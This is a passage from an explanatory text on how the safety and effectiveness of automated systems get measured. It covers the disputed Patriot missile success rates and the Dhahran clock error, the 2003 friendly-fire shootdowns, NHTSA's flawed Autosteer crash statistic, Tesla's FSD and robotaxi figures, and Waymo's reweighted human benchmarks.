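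The Army's early 1992 assessment relied mainly on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues informed, and it included reports from some crews that they had destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft report on ground damage, covering about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia working on it, and he reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled the craters and removed the debris. Davis mentions a photograph, supposedly of a disabled warhead, that actually showed a fuel tank.

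The Army dropped the spreadsheet in its April revision and collected more information about ground damage, but it still treated the absence of reported damage as evidence of success. This can inflate the success rate. Suppose 30 of 44 warheads explode on the ground and searchers find 18 of the craters. The Patriot stopped the 14 that didn't explode on the ground, or 32 percent. Counting every warhead without a known crater as a success gives 26, or 59 percent.

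Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended the reasoning at a congressional hearing in April 1992. He argued that a Scud warhead can demolish most houses, so people in a city could hardly miss an explosion. Hildreth accepted this for densely built areas. But about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills involved Scuds that might have been heading for open or thinly populated land. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged turned out to be duds, and a witness told Hildreth of warheads filled with concrete.

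Major General Jay Garner, testifying for the Army, said that the data collection was the best it could do, because "it was a war, not a test range". That is fair as an excuse, but it doesn't help anyone calculate the rate. No later inquiry could recover radar tracks that nobody had recorded or inspect craters that people had already filled. The Army also kept its scores for individual engagements secret, so outsiders couldn't compare them with other evidence case by case. (Missing mileage data cause a similar difficulty in a later case, Tesla's Autosteer.)

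### What television footage could show

Television crews filmed many of the engagements from hotel roofs. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used this footage, which the Army had rejected as a way of scoring hits and misses.

News cameras of the time recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the height of a typical interception moved about 70 metres between frames. Air stops the hot gas from an exploding Patriot within milliseconds, so the fireball stays almost still and can serve as a fixed point. Lewis and Postol measured how far the Scud moved on the screen between frames and used that distance as a scale to measure the gap between the Scud and the fireball.

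In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, the gap was nine jumps, or roughly 630 metres. The Patriot could have exploded at any moment between two frames, so the distance is uncertain by one jump, but even the lower figure of about 560 metres is more than 50 times the pellets' effective range. The fireball of a second Patriot covered the Scud on the screen, but the warhead emerged from it and exploded on the ground 11 seconds later. The Army apparently scored this engagement as a success.

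Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least about three jumps. Of the 33 attempts they classified, 25 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud, but each time the footage showed the warhead continuing, an explosion on the ground, or both. They later extended the work to 29 engagements and scored 28 as failures. They could not score the remaining one because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area.

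The Army claimed to have destroyed 52 percent of the warheads, which is about 23 of roughly 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol counted 28 failures, which would bring the total to 51. Even if they counted one or two Scuds twice, they must have classed some of the Army's kills as failures.

Most critics focused on the slow frame rate. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) collected objections from experts in industry, universities and government. They argued that a single camera cannot measure distance in three dimensions, that a Scud moves too far between frames, and that television editors might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. The objections about distance would be serious for a miss of 20 metres but matter little for one of several hundred, which is why Sullivan and colleagues rejected them. Lewis and Postol had also used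 unedited footage where they could get it.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Army's position on the videos, first estimated distances in them by assuming that the fireball was 8.8 metres across. He concluded that few of the apparent misses were large enough to be certain. At a meeting in 1993 he withdrew the calculation and accepted that the fireballs were much larger. He maintained that many of the flashes on the ground could have come from the impact of a dud warhead or a piece of the missile, which is harder to rule out from video alone. But eight of the 28 failures also involved extensive damage on the ground, so identifying them as failures does not depend on interpreting a flash.

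A later reply in the same journal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, objected that Postol and Lewis had chosen criteria that virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. The objection has some merit. In three engagements, the fireball covered the Scud and the footage did not clearly follow the warhead to the ground. Postol and Lewis scored all three as failures because they saw no sign that the warhead had broken up. They counted missing evidence of a kill as a failure, much as the Army had counted missing evidence of damage as a success. Without these three, 25 failures remain, still too many for the Army's figure to be right.

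Israeli officials also estimated that very few interceptions had succeeded. Moshe Arens, the wartime defence minister, said in 1993 that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the Army's claimed success rate implied about seven successes. The evidence points to a success rate well below the Army's claim, but it isn't good enough to establish whether the Patriot destroyed no warheads, four or ten.

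### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an army barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the air base there, Alpha Battery, never fired. If an engagement requires a launch, the deadliest failure of the war does not even count against the success rate. (Postol and Lewis included it among their failures.)

GAO traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

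1. The clock counted tenths of a second since the system was last switched on, and stored the count as a whole number. To predict where a Scud would be next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds with a fractional part.
2. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each tenth of a second came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second.
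3. The shortfall grew with the count, and it continued to grow until someone restarted the system.
4. The radar used the predicted position to set its "range gate", a window of sky in which to look for the Scud again. It ignored everything outside the window. As the clock error grew, the window moved away from the Scud.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
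|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the window had shifted by half its width and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar detected the incoming Scud, then searched for it in the wrong place and did not find it.

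Earlier use had given little chance to notice the fault. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one site, against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours the clock is off by about 0.014 seconds, during which an aircraft at that speed travels only 9 metres. Each restart set the clock back to zero, so the error depended on the number of hours since the last restart, which a log of total operating hours would not have shown.

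In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard cities and bases, and their targets flew more than twice as fast. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut the system down for an hour or two to install each version. Each shutdown would also have reset the clock, which may have helped hide the error.

On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received data from the few recorders in Israeli hands, which showed that the radar's tracking window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift was proportional to time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work out this 20-hour limit. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long.

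They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have removed the error, so telling crews to restart it every few hours would probably have been enough.

The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, according to GAO. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports, citing Army documents, that the tape with the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right, since the tape still had to travel to the battery in wartime.

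### Friendly aircraft in 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

By 2003, the Army had considerably improved the Patriot's defense against missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month of fighting, often past several Patriot batteries. The task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

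The dispute over 1991 was about how many Scuds the Patriot stopped. None of the competing success rates counted the friendly aircraft it correctly left alone, so even a reliable rate of 96 percent would have been no evidence of how well it avoided firing on them. In 1991 most batteries also guarded fixed sites behind the front, while in 2003 many moved forward with the troops, with many friendly aircraft overhead and few enemy missiles to find. Crews and computers had fired dozens of Patriots at debris and false targets in 1991, which was a warning, but those mistakes usually wasted only the interceptors.

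The loss rate depends on the unit of exposure. The two losses were 2 of 11 engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft), or 18 percent, but about one in 20,500 flights. By the rule of three, ruling out a per-flight rate that high in advance would have required about 61,500 flights without a mistake in conditions like those of 2003.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment didn't reply to the battery's query, probably because of a fault. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters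 that could see the wider picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they believed they were under attack. Their training had prepared them to recognise threats in general but not to spot false alarms.

People had even less of a role in the final decision to fire on the F/A-18. By later accounts, staff at a headquarters saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered launchers moved from standby to ready. The battery, which was in automatic mode, then fired.

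A Defense Science Board task force found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Automatic procedures make sense under heavy missile attack, when a person may be too slow to approve each shot. They made less sense in 2003, and the task force recommended that operators supervise and control the system more.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since its early years, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He wrote that earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither solved the problem nor prepared crews to deal with it. In his account, the Army had reduced crews to watching a machine they did not understand well enough to question. Hawley wanted longer and more demanding training to teach crews when the automation was likely to be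 wrong.

That might well have prevented the second loss. A commander who knew how often the software reported missiles that weren't there could have taken the batteries out of automatic mode before ordering the launchers to ready. It is less clear that a more sceptical crew would have spared the Tornado. They could have doubted the classification, but they had only a minute and little to check it against, with no reply from the aircraft and no direct line to headquarters.

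## Tesla Autosteer and the 40 percent claim

The problem with the crash statistics for Tesla's Autosteer was the measure of exposure (the miles driven), whereas the Patriot dispute was mostly about how to count successes. In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40 percent after they received Autosteer. Two years later a small data-analysis company obtained the underlying figures and found that NHTSA had left out much of the driving done before the cars received the software.

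Autosteer keeps a car in its lane. Tesla's Autopilot combines it with a cruise control that adjusts to the vehicle ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road all the time. NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007 in June 2016, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA (2017) closed the case without identifying a defect, and the 40 percent figure takes up one paragraph of the closing report.

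### How NHTSA calculated the rates

Tesla supplied mileage and airbag data for 43,781 cars. Some came with Autosteer, and others received it later as a software update. NHTSA divided the total number of crashes in which an airbag went off by the total miles driven, once for the period before Autosteer was installed and once for the period after. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quickly posted the result on Twitter, as Fortune (2017) reported.

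NHTSA published the rates without the counts behind them. Quality Control Systems Corp. requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued in June, as it recounts in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA refused, arguing that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against NHTSA's position, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

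NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently answered with two odometer readings, the last before installation and the first after it. For most of the cars, at least one reading was missing or the two did not match.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
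|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps in the data | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Only the 5,714 cars in the top row, 13 percent of the total, have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

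For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes but no miles before installation. For the 8,881 cars with a gap between their two readings, it ignored the miles driven in the gap, about 59 million in total. The crash rate for those 8,881 cars fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they drove all the ignored miles after installation, but rose from 0.44 to 0.71 if they drove them all before. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were largest among cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, so NHTSA probably undercounted miles before installation more than miles after it.

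About 41 million extra "before" miles would lower the earlier rate to the later one, eliminating the improvement. That is about 1,800 miles for each of the 23,141 cars with a gap or only a later reading.

### How missing miles create an improvement

Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles it drives before a software update, and 20 crashes in the 20 million miles it drives after. The rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods, so the update has not changed the crash rate.

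Now suppose the log is missing 4 million of the miles driven before the update but still includes all 10 crashes. The earlier rate becomes 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million, while the later rate is still 1, so the update appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent.

In general, if an update has no effect and the log contains a share s of the earlier miles and all of the later ones, the apparent reduction is 1 − s. The more of the earlier miles are missing, the better the update appears. If the same share of miles is missing from both periods, both rates will be too high, but the comparison will still be accurate.

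### Why the complete records don't settle it

In a statistical model of the 5,714 cars that accounted for mileage, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed, with a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 3.8. This doesn't establish that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous, because the same model oddly implied that driving more miles made a crash less likely. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggested that this could be because crashed cars spend time off the road for repairs, or that even these data are not accurate enough to assess Autosteer's effect.

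The simple comparison of rates is even less certain. With only 32 and 64 crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from almost no change to an increase of about 150 percent.

After Autosteer was installed, the cars with complete records also had an unusually high rate of 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.70 for all the other cars in the study. Nobody has explained the difference, so the results for these cars are weak evidence about the rest.

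Another problem is that every car in the study had lasted long enough to receive Autosteer. If a crash destroyed a car before the software was available, both are missing from the data, which makes the earlier crash rate look too low. About 19 missing crashes would explain the whole rise among the 5,714 cars. Of the 86 cars in the full study that had an airbag crash before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, as one would expect if cars damaged beyond repair were missing from the data.

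A better study would have compared these cars with Teslas of the same model years that never received Autopilot. NHTSA did not ask Tesla for data on those cars.

In 2016, Tesla called the evidence that Autopilot improved safety "unequivocal". According to Insurance Journal (2019), it also promoted the 40 percent figure. Tesla did not publicly object to the release of the data. By May 2018, NHTSA had called its own assessment of the crash rates "cursory". When the re-analysis appeared, NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest".

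The re-analysis shows that NHTSA had no sound basis for saying that Autosteer had lowered the crash rate, but it does not show that Autosteer raised it.

### Installed, in use and on which roads

Even with complete mileage data, NHTSA's crash rates would not have isolated the effect of using Autosteer. They cover all miles driven after installation, whether or not the driver had switched it on, as NHTSA acknowledges in a footnote to its report. If drivers used Autosteer for a quarter of their miles, and those miles were as risky as the others, the overall rate would have fallen by only 25 percent even if Autosteer had prevented every crash on them. For the rate to fall by 40 percent, drivers would have had to use Autosteer for at least 40 percent of their miles, or something else would have had to contribute.

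Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings could also explain some of the reported drop in crashes. Tesla activated these features before it released Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles were driven before Tesla activated them. Insurance research that Quality Control Systems Corp. cites linked Autopilot to 13 percent fewer collision claims, but to no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

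Counting only the miles with the system switched on solves this problem but introduces another, because drivers choose when to use it. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, where crashes per mile are less common than on city streets. Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 in cities, whether the driver or Autosteer is steering. If drivers do 90 percent of their automated miles on highways but only 40 percent of their manual miles, they will have 0.65 crashes per million automated miles and 1.4 per million manual miles. The automated miles will appear 54 percent safer even though the automation has no effect.

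### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets under the driver's supervision. Every quarter, Tesla publishes its crash figures for a rolling twelve months. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the latest figures for North America, from October 2026. Cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, which Tesla defines as those that set off an airbag or another restraint.

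| Kind of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6.01 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million |
| Older Tesla driven by hand, without them | 0.85 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 0.66 million |

Tesla claims that its cars have nine times fewer major collisions when using FSD than the US average. But Teslas driven by hand already have three times fewer, so only the remaining factor of three could be due to FSD.

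The US average is also questionable. Tesla calculates it from federal estimates of crashes that required towing a vehicle, which it says are the closest match to its own major collisions. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that tow-away crashes include many milder ones, and that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also pointed out that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. Including milder crashes and older cars in the average makes FSD look better.

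The letter drew on a Reuters investigation in which reporters interviewed 11 traffic-safety researchers. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarises the findings as a threefold inflation of Tesla's safety statistics. If the same correction applies to the latest figures, the ninefold advantage would shrink to about threefold. Seven former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars also told Reuters that they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to Carrier Management (2026). They had seen many failures, though their job may have shown them far more failures than uneventful trips.

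Tesla admits that its US average has limitations and prefers the comparison with its own cars driven by hand. That is a better benchmark because the cars and their sensors are much more alike, but it still doesn't account for where and when people choose to use FSD. The figures in the table imply 66 percent fewer major collisions than in manual driving. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla FSD, incidenti 4,1 volte inferiori* (2026) gives reductions of 45 percent on motorways, 69 percent on main roads, 50 percent in cities and 40 percent on local roads. These road-type figures are for 2025, so newer software may explain part of the difference between them and the overall figure. But we would also expect an overall reduction near the top of the range if people use FSD more on roads where crashes are rarer.

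Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds before impact. NHTSA's rules for reporting crashes use 30 seconds. If FSD gets a car into trouble and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash count and raises the count for manual driving. It is unclear how often this happens. Tesla also collects its data over mobile networks, and the senators warned that it may miss crashes violent enough to destroy the car's communications equipment.

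Tesla does not publish injury rates, saying that it collects the data automatically from the cars, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the rates.

Tesla's European figures are encouraging but rest on few crashes. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan Avrupa'da FSD hamlesi* (2026) reports 12 collisions with FSD over more than 100 million kilometres in five countries between April and August 2026. Tesla calculated that this was 4.1 times fewer than in manual driving. With so few collisions, the true factor could be from about 2 to 8, even if the roads were comparable.

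All these rates describe a car and an attentive driver working together. They can't show how FSD would do alone.

### The robotaxi service

Tesla's driverless taxis provide more direct evidence on that point, although the service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. The service reported 14 crashes in about eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, used an estimated 800,000 miles of driving to calculate a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

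That comparison is unfair to Tesla. The human rate appears to be Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, which count only if they set off an airbag or change the car's speed by at least 5 miles per hour within 150 milliseconds. Robotaxi reports include much gentler contact. The 43 reports by November 2026 had a median speed of about 1 mile per hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

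The early crashes were hard to judge because Tesla withheld every description of them as confidential business information, which no other operator of automated cars did. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

In two of the crashes, a remote operator took control of a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. A third followed in Houston. Tesla doesn't say how often remote operators take over, so Electrek (2026) could not calculate a crash rate for them.

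In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report on robotaxis it operates without a supervisor on board. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag crashes and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October. The last column shows how likely human drivers would have been to also have none over that distance, if Tesla's estimates of their crash rates are right.

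| Type of collision | Expected with human drivers, according to Tesla | Chance of none with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With injuries | 9.1 | 0.01 percent |
| With an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7 percent |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59 percent |

The absence of airbag crashes is real evidence in Tesla's favour. The absence of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists means little, since human drivers would probably have had none either. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, and human drivers would have had about 0.15 airbag crashes over that distance at their average rate.

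The injury count needs more caution, because Tesla includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the third vehicle went to hospital. This exclusion is reasonable for judging who caused the harm, but the comparison is fair only if the estimate of 9.1 expected collisions uses the same rule. The report also omits dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. NHTSA is looking into reports that robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

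More than two thirds of the miles were in Austin, and the robotaxis did not use motorways. Tesla gives total miles for each city, but outsiders have less information about Tesla than about Waymo, which publishes detailed crash data by city.

In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. The counter for driverless miles stood at about 3.6 million on 25 October. If the new total includes miles with a monitor on board, dividing the driverless cars' crashes by it would understate their crash rate.

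## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless miles in each city, a list of its crashes, and the human crash rates it compares them with. Outsiders struggled to get this kind of data from NHTSA and Tesla. On 24 September 2026, Waymo extended its published record to the end of June, when its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
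|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent | 841 |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who caused them, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its car. Its taxis are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but this can't explain much of the lower rate of injury crashes. Airbag crashes are down by as much, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

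### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95 percent figure rests on very few events. Let E be the number of serious crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles, and O the number that Waymo had. Waymo gives the difference, E − O, as 55, and the unrounded reduction as 94.8 percent. So

E = 55 / 0.948 = 58

O = 58 − 55 = 3

A count of three could easily have been one or six by luck. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.62 to 8.77 around a count of 3. If the expected count were 0.62, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or more crashes, and if it were 8.77, there would be the same chance of three or fewer. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

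This calculation treats the 58 as exact. Random error in that figure matters little, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. But if the method overstates the human rate, the interval does not account for that error.

Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If late reports added three serious crashes, the count would double, but the reduction would still be 90 percent.

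The same arithmetic works for each city.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes | Serious crashes: Waymo's / expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 percent | 1 / 10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 percent | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 percent | 0 / 10 |
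| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 percent | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 percent | 0 / 1.9 |

Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for the last three cities. That is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would almost never cover the same miles without a serious crash. It means little in Atlanta, where human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of doing so.

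Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo (2026) quoted in June, thinks that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Waymo's injury rate is fairly steady, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to human drivers is much larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix almost entirely because San Francisco's human benchmark is more than three times as high. How Waymo calculates the benchmark is therefore the most important thing to check when assessing the percentages.

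### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction also varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the crashes with a reported injury, in all five cities together.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
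| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59 percent |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected of human drivers, even though these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, against an expected sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, explains that a type that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of the crashes that remain. Front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share because the other types, taken together, fell further.

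The drop is probably smaller because a car can brake for a red-light runner but can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. The totals combine crashes in which Waymo's car was in front with those in which it was behind, so we can't confirm this from them, but there is some evidence in the airbag data. Among crashes in which any vehicle's airbag goes off, the car's own airbag does so in about two thirds of cases in the human benchmark, but in only about one sixth for Waymo's cars. We would expect this if other vehicles often hit Waymo's cars from behind, because rear impacts seldom set off the front airbags.

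### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo has exact figures for its own cars. Most of the work in the comparison is estimating the figures for human drivers and making sure both sets cover the same things.

1. Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company operating automated cars, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Many of these reports concern trivial contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was properly parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.
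2. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers take crashes from state databases of police reports and miles from official traffic estimates, both for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes.
3. NHTSA estimates that drivers never report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. The reported crashes are then 68 percent of the true number, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human injury rate by 47 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.
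4. The researchers remove freeways from the human crashes and miles, because Waymo has driven little on them and crashes per mile are usually rarer there. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have since worked out freeway benchmarks for later comparisons.
5. They reweight the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive.

In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own cars in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Compared with the rate for crashes, a fleet that drove exactly like the average person would look nearly 80 percent worse than average.

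Waymo's injury rate is lower than that of human drivers with or without the correction for unreported crashes. The correction is the easiest step to dispute, because it applies one national estimate to every city, and Waymo accepts that reporting may vary from place to place. Without it, the human rate drops from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 74 percent lower instead of 82 percent.

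### Reweighting by where the cars drive

A taxi fleet goes where its passengers want to go, which tends to be the busy parts of a city. Suppose a city has two districts. Human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the quiet one and 6 in the busy one, and they drive 80 percent of their miles in the quiet one. Their overall rate is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8

The fleet drives only 30 percent of its miles in the quiet district and 70 percent in the busy one, and has 3 crashes per million miles. Compared with 2.8, it looks 7 percent worse than human drivers. But people who drove where the fleet drives would have more crashes too. To find out how many, multiply each district's human rate by the fleet's share of miles there, and add up the results:

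reweighted benchmark = sum over districts of (fleet's share of miles × human crash rate)

= 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8

The fleet's rate of 3 is 37.5 percent better than that.

Reweighting can also show that a fleet performs worse than the raw benchmark suggests. Suppose another company drove 95 percent of its miles in the quiet district and had 2.5 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate would be 11 percent below the raw benchmark of 2.8 but 14 percent above its reweighted benchmark of 2.2.

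*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for Waymo, where all five authors work. Their districts are map squares averaging 1.27 square kilometres. They would have preferred smaller squares, but police reports don't always give the exact location of a crash, and the traffic data leave out many local streets.

Reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco by 38 percent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 21 percent in Los Angeles and 14 percent in Phoenix. The rate for serious injuries rose 47 percent in San Francisco and 20 percent in Phoenix, with no clear change in Los Angeles.

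The correction changes as a fleet expands. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so reweighting lowered the human benchmark at first. Reweighting began to raise the benchmark as the service spread to the busier north-east of the city. An early Waymo fleet near Phoenix, which served only the suburb of Chandler, needed a correction of just 1 percent. A company that tests in quiet suburbs and compares itself with a whole county can therefore get a good result without driving any better than the human drivers in those suburbs.

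Reweighting improves Waymo's comparison with human drivers most in San Francisco, but even there it accounts for little of the reduction. If the factor from 2024 still applies, undoing the reweighting lowers the human drivers' injury rate in the city from 6.71 to about 4.9 per million miles. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to about 3.3, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 80 percent below that.

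The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the traffic data give only annual averages. Chen and colleagues found older San Francisco data broken down by time of day. Waymo drove 46 percent of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 27 percent for human drivers. Since crashes are more frequent per mile at night, adjusting for the hour would have raised the human injury rate by 5 percent and the serious-injury rate by 12 percent. The comparison therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage slightly.

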